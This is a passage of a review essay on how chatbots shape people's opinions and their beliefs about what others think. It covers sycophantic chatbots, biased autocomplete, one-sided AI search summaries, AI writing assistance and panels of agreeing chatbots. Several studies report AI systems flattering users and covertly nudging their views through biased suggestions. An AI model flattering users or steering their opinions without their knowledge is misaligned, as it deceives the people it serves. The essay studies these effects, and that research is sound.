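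The random sequences did more to reduce false certainty than to help people find the rule. Confidence fell by 57 points on average in that group, and seven in ten of the group still didn't find the rule. More of them also failed to give a final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sequences), but the gap in confidence between the groups is much too wide for missing ratings to explain. The evidence on who found the rule is less solid, because the difference between confirming and contradicting sequences could easily be due to chance.

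Batista and Griffiths point out that the game is abstract and has low stakes. They say an agreeable chatbot may deny people the independent view they want when checking a social norm, but they didn't test this. The effect could be weaker for norms than for number rules, because someone who wonders whether leaving a party early is rude has been to many parties, while participants in the game had seen a single sequence.

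### People who decide without a chatbot

Unlike Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Conlon and Schwardmann included a comparison without a chatbot. They found that talking to an ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, which few researchers expected. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two sides further apart. The survey had just explained sycophancy to them, which may have made them expect more harm.

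The ordinary chatbot also made participants more confident that their final decision was the best one for them. That isn't necessarily a bad sign, because their answers also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, such as estimating someone's tax bill. The chatbot didn't significantly change how sure the two sides were of their original leanings. Agreement combined with useful information can evidently make people more confident and better informed, whereas the ordinary chatbot in the number game only made them more confident.

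One likely reason for the difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot also raised points against the participant's leaning, and people could discount some of what it said in their favour. In the number game, participants couldn't tell that the next sequence had been picked to suit them. Conversations about personal conflicts fall between these two cases. Users know that chatbots flatter, as Dan Jurafsky, one of Cheng's co-authors, told Stanford, but they can't tell which objections a reply has left out.

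The findings are also limited as evidence about norms. Most of the 30 tasks were economic, such as how to invest $1,000. In the eight that raised moral questions, the two sides' decisions moved closer by only 0.07 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no change. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that agreement may do more harm where people's identities are at stake, and cite the studies of politics and personal conflict as signs of this.

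### Feeling right without expecting agreement

In these four studies, only Conlon and Schwardmann report estimates of how many other people would side with the participant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked participants about their own conduct, their intentions and their opinion of the adviser. Rathje and colleagues report attitudes, certainty and comparisons with the average person's traits. Batista and Griffiths asked only about number sequences.

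Even without a chat, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants expected others to share their leaning, as the false consensus effect would predict. The two sides' guesses about other people's choices were 0.57 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by about a fifth, but by only an eighth in a simpler analysis that didn't adjust for differences between people and tasks, so the result is somewhat fragile.

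Participants who talked to the extra-sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right without coming to think that more people agreed with them. This is the best available evidence on whether feeling right and expecting agreement go together. Compared with no chat, the chatbot widened the gap in how sure the two sides were of their own leanings by 0.12 standard deviations. The gap in their guesses about others didn't change (−0.004, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to +0.07).

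This is one comparison, and Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test whether the two effects differed. The guesses were also about what others would do, which is closer to a descriptive norm than an injunctive one. But the result shows that a rise in confidence doesn't prove that beliefs about others have changed. The two-point rise in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' first experiment could therefore have accompanied a large change in participants' beliefs about others, a small one or none.

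### What a direct test would need

A direct test would use everyday conflicts that a representative sample of people had already judged, so that researchers knew what share would blame each party. Participants would give their own verdict and separately estimate that share, and they would be paid for accurate estimates. The conflicts should include some in which most people side with the participant and some in which most don't. Otherwise an agreeable chatbot could look accurate because its users were in the majority.

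One group would talk to an agreeing chatbot, one to a disagreeing chatbot and one to an ordinary chatbot, while a fourth would discuss cats and dogs with a chatbot. The agreeing replies would have to give a verdict without stating what most people think. Another group would get the same replies from a single person.

That would still leave the false consensus effect as a possible explanation. Looking only at participants whose verdict stayed the same would help a little, but they may differ from those who changed their minds. It would be cleaner to add a group whose chatbot agrees with them but warns that most people would not. If that group felt as right as the others but expected less agreement, then feeling right and expecting agreement could change separately. If its members still expected more agreement than people who hadn't discussed the conflict, their own change of mind would be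 a likelier cause than anything the chatbot had told them about others.

Testing this would not require an unusually large study. If participants' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 400 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had about 400 people in each group of their live experiment, so by adding one question they could have tested whether the people who felt more in the right also thought that more people would agree with them.

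## Changes in opinion and changes in beliefs about others' opinions

Like the experiments on personal conflicts, most studies of AI and opinion ask participants only about their own views. But AI tools can change people's opinions without telling them anything about other people. In at least one experiment, a chatbot changed participants' beliefs about other people but not their own opinions.

### Biased writing suggestions

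In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published a study in *Science Advances* on autocomplete, the feature that suggests the next words as someone types. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2,582 people in two experiments each wrote a short essay on a debatable topic. In the first experiment, the 1,485 participants wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group got no suggestions but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing.

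Participants who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list. Opinions shifted even among the participants who saw suggestions but never accepted one, about 30% of that group. It is unlikely that they just happened to agree with the AI, because people who turn down every argument for testing are probably more opposed to it than average to begin with.

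For the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some participants saw suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned left or right depending on the topic. Their opinions moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's didn't change.

Few participants noticed any of this. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those given AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped".

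Warnings may work better against a chatbot that argues openly. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold on a policy. It was less persuasive to those who had first read that its training data was skewed towards the other party's sources. Learning that a chatbot favours the other party gives people a stronger reason to resist than a general warning does. People can also resist an opponent's argument more easily than a suggested ending to their own sentence.

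### Why the writing study needs no consensus inference

Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three possible explanations. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, they may work out what they think from their own essay, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations, but none involves a belief about other people.

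A study of the writing process makes these results more plausible. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written about whether social media is good for society, using an AI whose suggestions favored one side. The interviewers played back each session so participants could explain what they were doing. Writers often read a suggestion before they had finished forming their own idea, and then developed the suggested one. In the logs of 1,291 writing sessions, topics from the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. This could explain how the suggestions influenced the people who never pressed the tab key to accept one. The writers felt fully in control, since they could always edit the result.

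Two results of the Science Advances study also make it less likely that participants assumed the AI's view was the majority's. Participants could have learned the AI's view as easily from the list of arguments as from the suggestions, but the suggestions had more effect. A warning that the AI was biased should have weakened the inference, because a biased tool is a poor guide to public opinion, but the warnings made no difference.

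Neither result rules out the inference. Some participants may have skimmed the list or ignored the warnings, and the reports of the study don't describe any question about other people's views.

### Search summaries

Many people now see an AI summary above their search results whether or not they wanted one. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. Participants with the same topic saw the same 12 results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o that covered only the benefits or only the harms, while the control group saw no summary.

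Participants then rated their attitude to the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and their support for a related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved these ratings towards its stance, compared with the control group.

| Outcome (six-point scales) | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 |
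| Intention | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Policy support | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

The two kinds of summary together significantly affected all three outcomes, but the summaries of benefits clearly changed only attitudes. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle strengthened the effect on attitudes but not on the other two outcomes. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic and on those who trusted AI more.

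The summaries contained no facts that the control group hadn't also seen, and the groups spent about the same time on the page, but the emphasis differed. Readers of the benefits summary saw the case for raw milk twice and the case against it once, which could easily improve their opinion of raw milk without their thinking about how many people drink it.

Some readers might have seen the summary as a sign of agreement. The raw milk example says that "studies indicate" a benefit and mentions "proponents", so a reader could conclude that most researchers approve. That would be a belief about experts, not the public, and Xu and colleagues did not measure beliefs about either group's opinions.

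Product reviews are different because a summary of them openly reports what other people think. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested Amazon's AI summaries on 278 people. They found that both the summaries and individual reviews changed opinions of products, and that negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. A shopper who reads that customers dislike a kettle may well trust those customers, so a belief about others' opinions could change the shopper's own. But the shopper learns those opinions directly from the summary and doesn't have to infer them from the AI's opinion.

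### When only the belief about others changes

Conversely, people's beliefs about others' opinions can change while their own opinions stay the same. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* reports a five-wave survey of 1,063 people, in which participants came to see stronger public support for same-sex marriage after the US Supreme Court ruled in its favour in June 2015. According to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), this happened regardless of political ideology, while participants' own attitudes didn't change. In a separate experiment, participants changed both their own attitudes and their beliefs about the norm after reading that a favourable ruling was likely.

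People who treated the ruling as a sign of public opinion were making something close to the consensus inference, since nine judges are not a sample of the public. People don't make this inference from every ruling. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* examined the decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, using surveys from before the draft leaked, after the leak and after the official release. The abortion ruling did not directly influence personal opinions, and beliefs about the norm moved away from the ruling's position. People had probably heard a great deal about what other Americans thought of abortion and of the ruling.

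If people treat chatbots the same way, an answer will change their idea of public opinion mainly when they have little other information about it. The comparison is loose, because a court ruling is major news and people also learn how others react to it, while a chatbot's answer is usually private.

### A chatbot with a party and a position

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a chatbot can change beliefs about others without changing opinions. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and described their position on it. GPT-4.1 summarised the position in a statement, which participants could correct. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with the statement and how much they thought Democrats and Republicans would agree with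 it. The difference between their ratings for the two parties, which averaged 49.5 points, is the perceived issue polarisation, or how far apart the participant believes the parties are.

Each participant then discussed the issue with a GPT-4.1 chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. For example, a Democrat who opposed the government's tariffs might have talked to a chatbot that spoke as a Republican who also opposed them. In real conversations, members of the same party usually agree, so it is hard to tell whether people react to the party or to the opinion. The study therefore assigned party and agreement separately, which gave four groups in a two-by-two design.

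The table shows how the other groups' perceived gap between the parties after the conversation differed from that of the group whose chatbot shared their party and opinion.

| Chatbot's party | Chatbot agreed | Chatbot disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | comparison group | −4.6 points |
| The other party | −9.6 points | about −1 point |

The last figure follows from the averages Kim and colleagues report for the pairs of groups. The gap shrank most when an opponent agreed, almost entirely because participants placed the other party 11.3 points closer to themselves. When a member of their own party disagreed, the main change was that they placed their own party 5.4 points further away.

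Participants' own positions didn't measurably change in any group, so the false consensus effect is an unlikely explanation. The lack of change is less surprising for the agreeing opponent, because that chatbot gave participants no reason to change their minds. Most of them also presumably agreed almost completely with a summary of their own position from the start, so their ratings had little room to rise.

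The chatbot that disagreed from within the participant's own party is the better test of whether beliefs about others' opinions can change without a change in one's own opinion. It gave participants a reason to reconsider both the issue and what their party thinks about it, but on average only their beliefs about the party changed. A blunter chatbot might have changed more minds. Only 54% of that group said afterwards that the chatbot had mostly disagreed with them, perhaps because the researchers had told it to stay civil.

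Every group had a political conversation, so the 9.6 points are a difference between groups rather than a fall from 49.5. Part of the difference could come from the comparison group, if talking to an agreeable member of their own party made participants see the parties as further apart. Participants rated the agreeing opponent and the disagreeing party member below the midpoint for how accurately they represented their party. They may have partly discounted what they heard, or given the answer they thought was expected even though they didn't believe the chatbot was typical. Kim and colleagues treat the immediate results as upper bounds on any lasting change.

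At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again in what looked like an unrelated study. Only one effect remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still placed their party 3.9 points further away. The 9.6-point effect had shrunk to 3.6 points, and although the remaining effect could be due to chance, it may have faded rather than disappeared.

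### What the party label adds

In this experiment, participants knew from the Republican label whose opinion they were supposedly hearing, so they only had to generalise from one member to the party. Ordinary chatbots have no such label, so if one says that tariffs are a bad idea, the user must also decide whether anyone else holds that opinion. The experiment shows that a conversation with an AI can change beliefs about a group, but not that people make the consensus inference without a label. In the die-rolling experiment, Leib and colleagues found a change in norm beliefs without such a label, but players rated the norm only after deciding whether to lie.

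Users can supply the label themselves by asking what Republicans think. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. They asked 500 Democrats and Republicans to guess how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. Participants then spent ten minutes with GPT-4o, which answered as a typical member of that party, and guessed again. Their guesses became, on average, 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale.

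The chatbots were inaccurate. Real Republicans averaged 3.73 on the questions, while the chatbot that represented them scored 3.08. But Democrats had guessed even lower, so moving their guesses towards the chatbot's exaggerated score brought them closer to the truth. Republicans already had a fairly good idea of what Democrats thought, and their guesses improved much less. A chatbot with the same inaccuracies could mislead someone whose beliefs were already accurate.

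This part of the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions a second time. Participants reported their own environmental views only before the conversation, so the study couldn't measure whether those views also changed.

### When AI edits what people write

A chatbot can also affect what people who never use it believe about others' opinions. We learn what others think partly by reading what they write, and many of them now write with AI. If the AI changes how their opinions are expressed, readers get a distorted impression of what they think.

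In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals as a rating, a list of reasons and a full paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on one of these, which participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They made changes 23% of the time and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time.

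Another 10,017 people, who didn't know AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and guessed what the writers were like. The researchers left out AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own, because people would be unlikely to use those. The table shows some of the differences between the AI-assisted paragraphs and the ones people wrote alone.

| How the writer seemed | Difference with AI (points on a 0–100 scale) |
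|---|---|
| Extreme in their opinion | +4.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |

The AI-assisted paragraphs also seemed clearer and much more informative, and readers were more likely to think the writers were educated, well-paid native English speakers. All three models distorted impressions in largely the same ways. The effects were smaller but still present when the AI worked from a complete paragraph.

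These readers judged individual writers, not the British public. If everyone on both sides of an issue wrote with AI, and readers took the paragraphs at face value and generalised from them, each side would seem 4.5 points more extreme and the two sides 9 points further apart. If only a third of people used AI, the two sides would seem 3 points further apart. Readers could still judge correctly how many people were on each side, because the paragraphs would overstate only how strongly people held their opinions.

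The loss of anger could affect injunctive norms in particular, because readers may not recognize a complaint that an AI has made friendlier. The drop of 3.7 points is small, though, and the paragraphs were about politics rather than manners.

Most writers didn't want to seem more extreme, but warning them that AI might have this effect didn't make them edit more. In a follow-up, Röttger and colleagues had the AI write several versions and used a trained model to pick the one predicted to distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but writers also preferred the AI's paragraph less often (49% of the time, down from 59%). Companies that want people to use their writing tools therefore have little reason to reduce the exaggeration.

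The same texts can change readers' own opinions. In another follow-up with 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs that most distorted impressions of the writer moved readers 2.9 points further towards the writer's position than paragraphs the same writers wrote unaided. Those that distorted impressions least were not clearly more persuasive than the unaided paragraphs. The main study and this follow-up had different participants, so the results don't show whether the readers who were persuaded also misjudged the writers.

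Some AI editing shifts posts on both sides of an issue in the same direction instead of making both sides seem more extreme. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models improve or draft social media posts with instructions to preserve the original meaning. Classifiers scored each text from "against" to "in favour", and the scores still shifted consistently on most topics. One of Google's Gemma models, for instance, made posts more favourable to feminism whether the writer was for or against it.

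Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled a network in which people read each other's edited posts. At each step, a person's opinion becomes

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion that others appear to hold

where λ is how stubborn the person is. Suppose that everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 80. Everyone then appears to be at 53. If λ is 0.2, opinions settle at about 58.6, so the final change is almost three times as large as the first nudge. With more stubborn people (λ = 0.5), they settle at 52.7. The model assumes that people move towards what others seem to think, and in this example every post goes through the AI, so the numbers only illustrate how a small bias could grow.

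In the example with less stubborn people, readers at first see an average opinion of 53 when the true average is 50, an overestimate of 3 points. By the end they see 60.7 when the true average is 58.6, an overestimate of about 2 points. Their belief about others has become more accurate because real opinions have moved towards the mistaken estimate. A survey that compared perceived and actual opinion only at the end would show a small misperception, but not the change in opinion that the misperception had caused.

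## The influence of several chatbots that agree

A guest who doubts one chatbot's answer about whether it was rude to leave a party early can ask four others. If all five say it wasn't, the guest may feel as reassured as if five friends had said so. In Asch's line experiment, people went along with a unanimous group partly because they thought it might be right and partly because disagreeing was uncomfortable. Five chatbots that agree could influence the guest for both reasons or only one. The guest could also treat their answers as one opinion repeated five times.

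### Pressure from a group of chatbots

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment in which just over 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The chatbots had names and cartoon faces, and they agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. All groups heard the same scripted arguments, which either came from a single chatbot or were divided among several.

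Participants felt more pressure to agree when several chatbots opposed them. On a seven-point scale, they rated this pressure an average of 2.94 with one chatbot, 3.85 with three and 3.75 with five. One participant compared the five to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Some of this pressure may have come from an extra chatbot that hosted the discussion. Two participants said they felt like outsiders when the host pointed out that the others all agreed.

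The effect on opinions was less consistent. Among people whose chatbots disagreed with them, those who talked to three chatbots moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked to one moved 0.16 points away from it. In separate analyses of each topic, three chatbots had more effect than one on opinions about video games but not on opinions about self-driving cars. Five chatbots did not move people significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents seemed pushy and provoked resistance, but each group had only about 30 people, so the difference between three and five could easily be chance.

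About a third of participants found the opposing arguments convincing whether one, three or five chatbots made them, and ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly either. Participants apparently felt outnumbered without thinking that the majority was more likely to be right. If so, they had little reason to infer that most people share the chatbots' view, but the experiment included no question about other people's views.

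### Factual questions and questions of value

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, varied how many of three chatbots disagreed. Their 127 British and American participants each discussed a question of fact, such as whether koalas are bears, and a question of value, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 at the start and after each of four rounds of chatbot messages.

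In one group, all three chatbots opposed the participant throughout. In a second, one opposed the participant and two agreed. In a third, one opposed the participant at first, and the other two joined it in the third and fourth rounds. The table shows averages across the four rounds, calculated from the statistical model that Lee and Lee report. A negative number means participants moved further towards their own side.

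| Chatbots' positions | Facts: distance moved in any direction | Facts: net movement towards the opposing view | Values: distance moved in any direction | Values: net movement towards the opposing view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three opposed | 31 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| One opposed | 24 | 13 | 11 | −2 |
| Opposition spread from one to three | 18 | 3 | 11 | −5 |

On factual questions, unanimous opposition made people change their answers the most, but it didn't reliably bring them closer to the chatbots' view than a lone dissenter did. Among participants whom all three chatbots opposed, 24% were closer to the chatbots' view after every round than they had been at the start, 17% were further away after every round, and the rest went back and forth. One likely reason is that the chatbots opposed each participant's first answer, so they argued for the truth when that answer was wrong and for a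 falsehood when it was right.

On questions of value, the number of chatbots opposing the participant made no detectable difference. Only 9% to 12% of participants switched sides at any point, compared with 26% to 46% on the factual questions. This suggests that it would be hard for a united group of chatbots to change someone's mind about whether tipping is a duty. But what most customers do, or think people should do, is a factual question that a survey could answer. Agreement among chatbots could therefore change a person's belief about a norm more than it changes their own opinion. Lee and Lee didn't test this, because they asked participants only for their own views.

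Unanimity also made some participants suspicious. One said the agreement "looked coordinated or scripted". Trust in the chatbots averaged about 3.5 out of 7 when all three opposed the participant and 4.7 when only one did. Lee and Lee take this as a sign that people respect a dissenter. But in the second case the other two chatbots sided with the participant, and people tend to trust chatbots that agree with them.

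On questions with a right answer, people seem to treat agreement as evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants predicted facts about strangers, such as whether someone earned over $50,000, and could revise each prediction after seeing the AI advisers' answers. With three advisers, participants switched to the panel's answer on income 84% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 44% when it split two to one. The figures were 56% and 28% for whether a defendant would reoffend, and 63% and 35% for whether someone wanted a second date.

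The experimenters did not assign agreement at random, so the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways, such as being easier. But the pattern also held when following the panel was a mistake. Participants who had been right at first kept their answer only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task, when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60% to 75% when the panel was split and its majority was wrong. People followed three or five advisers about as often as they followed one, so unanimity apparently mattered more than the number of advisers.

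### Norms among chatbots and norms among people

*Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025), a small study, measured perceived norms directly. Its 29 participants said how much of their pay, up to $5, they would give to the charity Save the Children, then discussed donating with five chatbots and decided again. Thirteen participants met chatbots whose profiles resembled them in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, while the other 16 met chatbots with different profiles.

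The average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04 among people whose chatbots resembled them and from $0.16 to $0.38 among the others, though this second increase was just short of statistical significance. People whose chatbots resembled them also gave higher ratings for how common donating was in the group (by about 1.3 standard deviations) and how strongly the group approved of it (by about 1.9).

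"The group" apparently meant the chatbots. One item, for example, referred to pressure felt "when the agents in my group are donating". A participant who had just heard five chatbots praise donating could give a high rating by reporting what they had said. The rating would then reflect an accurate belief about the chatbots, which needn't affect what the participant thinks other people give.

Feng and colleagues conclude that talking to the chatbots strengthened perceived norms. But every participant talked to chatbots, and the reported norm ratings compare the two groups rather than ratings before and after the conversations. The difference between the groups is still interesting, because both heard chatbots argue for donating. Perhaps people with similar chatbots were partly thinking of real people like themselves. Asking how many Americans of the participant's own age would donate could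 have tested this.

### Evidence or pressure?

In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) tried to measure informational and normative influence separately. They asked 60 Americans to play a junior doctor deciding between appendicitis and another bowel disease. Participants saw one symptom and the diagnoses of up to three clinicians, some human and some AI. The clinicians appeared only as entries in a medical record. The researchers told participants that the symptom and each clinician were right two-thirds of the time, and that every clinician had independent information about the patient.

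Each source therefore doubles the odds in favour of the diagnosis it supports. From participants' stated confidence, the researchers estimated how much weight they actually gave each source. Ignoring a slight overall preference for appendicitis, the result was

odds of appendicitis = 2^(1.41*s* + 1.00*h* + 0.87*a*)

where *s* is +1 if the symptom points to appendicitis and −1 if it doesn't, *h* is the number of human clinicians who favour appendicitis minus the number who don't, and *a* is the same for AI clinicians. Someone who reasoned perfectly would give every source a weight of 1.

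Suppose three clinicians diagnose appendicitis but the symptom is evidence against it. The correct probability of appendicitis is 80%. The formula predicts that participants will estimate 75% if the clinicians are human and 70% if they are AI. Participants gave slightly too much weight to their own evidence, but AI clinicians who all agreed still influenced them almost as much as human clinicians who all agreed.

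Zhong and colleagues interpret the response to evidence as informational influence. It was similar for human and AI advisers, although the test could rule out only a large difference. They interpret the extra weight on human advice as normative influence. This is debatable because participants may have doubted that the AI was as accurate as the instructions said, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. In a second study, 50 people saw the advisers' accuracy on screen as it varied, and they gave human and AI advice the same weight of 0.30.

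Participants in the second study also took accuracy into account. They followed a majority of three about 75% of the time when it was more accurate than the lone dissenter, and about 32% of the time when it was less accurate. It made no difference whether the majority was human or AI.

Earlier experiments with avatars and robots often found no normative influence. According to Zhong and colleagues, many of them used versions of Asch's line task, in which the right answer is obvious. People who can see the answer don't need information from the group, so they would follow it mainly to fit in. Few people seem to care whether an avatar accepts them, and conformity appeared mainly when the avatars or robots had strong human cues, such as a realistic face or gaze. These results don't rule out informational influence on questions people can't settle by looking.

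Song and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since their participants felt more pressure but no more informational influence. However, their chatbots had faces and talked with participants, who told them their opinions, while the AI clinicians were entries in a record. Their topics were also matters of opinion, on which the number of chatbots that agree proves little. The guest who asks five chatbots in separate windows is more like Zhong and colleagues' participants. The chatbots don't have access to each other's answers, so they don't form a group that could leave the guest out, and any influence is probably informational.

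### How much five chatbots are worth

Zhong and colleagues' participants were right to count each clinician separately, because the instructions guaranteed that the clinicians had independent information. Chatbots learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes, so nobody can guarantee that their information is independent.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models. They compared 71 of them on one set of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. For 349 models tested on questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

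Some of this agreement may come from flaws in the tests, which would make it less worrying. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that flaws in its test explained some of the agreement on questions that all 37 of its models had answered "incorrectly", including a few on which all or nearly all chose the same answer. Faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain most of the correlation in the larger comparison, though, since two models were often both wrong on questions that others answered correctly.

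A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. Suppose *n* chatbots estimate what share of people would mind a guest leaving early. Their errors are typically the same size, and the correlation between any two chatbots' errors is *r*. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With five chatbots and *r* = 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more chatbots helps very little, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7.

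The 60% agreement rate measures how often two wrong models pick the same wrong answer, so it can't be used as a value of *r*. A better guide is Strimling and colleagues' study of American manners, in which the correlations between four models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Correlations in that range would make five chatbots worth between 1.5 and 2.3 independent ones.

In the earlier example, the guest began with a vague estimate that 50% of people would approve, and one person's approval raised it to 55%. Approval from five people would raise it to 67%. If each chatbot counts as one person but their errors are correlated to this extent, approval from five chatbots should raise it only to between 56% and 59%. A guest who counts them as five separate people will overestimate how much evidence their answers provide.

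Agreement among five chat windows running the same model would be even weaker evidence. The experiments by Song and colleagues and by Lee and Lee each used a single model for all their chatbots. Participants in Lee and Lee's study sometimes questioned whether the chatbots were copies of one another.

When someone asks five chatbots about a quarrel, all five read the same one-sided story and lean towards the person who told it, so they may agree even if their training has nothing in common. Asking a neutral question would remove this source of agreement, but not the errors that come from shared training text.

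### Mistaking one source for many

People tend to treat overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were separate, a mistake economists call "correlation neglect". In recent experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, both individuals and small groups often made this mistake (cited in Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*).

People can get better at distinguishing independent agreement from repetition as they see more posts. In two experiments in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, participants saw a growing number of posts supporting a claim on a mock social media site and rated their confidence in the claim. The posts came either from one source that repeated itself or from several independent sources. After a few posts, both had about the same effect. As the number grew, the independent sources became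 more persuasive than the repeated one.

This is only partly reassuring about chatbots. Someone who wants a second opinion will probably ask only two or three chatbots, and the experiments found that people treat repeated and independent sources alike when there are only a few posts. Chatbots also have different names, logos and owners, so their common origins are harder to notice than repeated posts from one account. However, participants in Song and colleagues' study found several chatbots no more convincing than one, and the researchers suggest this is because people think of AIs as drawing on the same system or data. If that is right, users who suspect a common source may discount agreement without being told to.

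Participants in the social media experiments rated how confident they were in the claim, not how many people believed it. When a claim is about a norm, such as "most people tip", confidence in it is a belief about other people, so the same mistake would directly distort the perceived norm.

### When more advice brings more disagreement

Asking more chatbots can also spoil an impression of unanimity. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if advisers err independently and each is right more often than wrong, their majority becomes more reliable as their number grows. Sasahara and colleagues point out that the person asking also sees more disagreement. If each of *K* advisers is right with probability *p*, and *q* = 1 − *p*, the chance that at least one disagrees with the others is

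1 − *p*^*K* − *q*^*K*

They are more interested in a clear split, with at least two advisers on each side, which has probability

1 − *q*^(*K*−1)(*Kp* + *q*) − *p*^(*K*−1)(*Kq* + *p*)

The formulas give these results for advisers who are each right 80% of the time:

| Advisers | At least one disagrees | At least two on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 67% | 26% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% |
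| 20 | 99% | 93% |

Users can often see a clear split even when the majority is almost certainly right. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is correct in more than 99.999% of cases, but the user sees a clear split in about 61% of them.

These are mathematical results about independent advisers, and Sasahara and colleagues collected no data from people. The model also applies only to questions with a right answer, such as "Would most people think I was rude?", so it may not apply to "Was I rude?"

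Sasahara and colleagues found in simulations that chatbots that share errors disagree less often. To illustrate, suppose that five advisers, each right 80% of the time, all give one shared answer in 60% of cases and answer independently in the rest. The correlation between whether any two of them are right is then 0.6, and the chance of any disagreement is 27%, compared with 67% if they always answered independently. Shared errors therefore make agreement more common and less informative, and a user can't tell from five matching answers whether the chatbots reached them independently.

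When chatbots disagree, the effect depends on how they split. In *More Isn't Always Better*, advice from five AIs made participants' predictions more accurate when the panel split four to one, but not when it split three to two. The researchers think near-even splits confused people. On a question about norms, a split could be useful if it prompts the guest to consider that people disagree about whether leaving early is rude. But if three chatbots say it isn't rude and two say it is, that doesn't mean 60% of people would approve, since the split may come from how companies trained the chatbots rather than from differences in whose opinions they reflect.

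## Habits learned with chatbots and behaviour towards people

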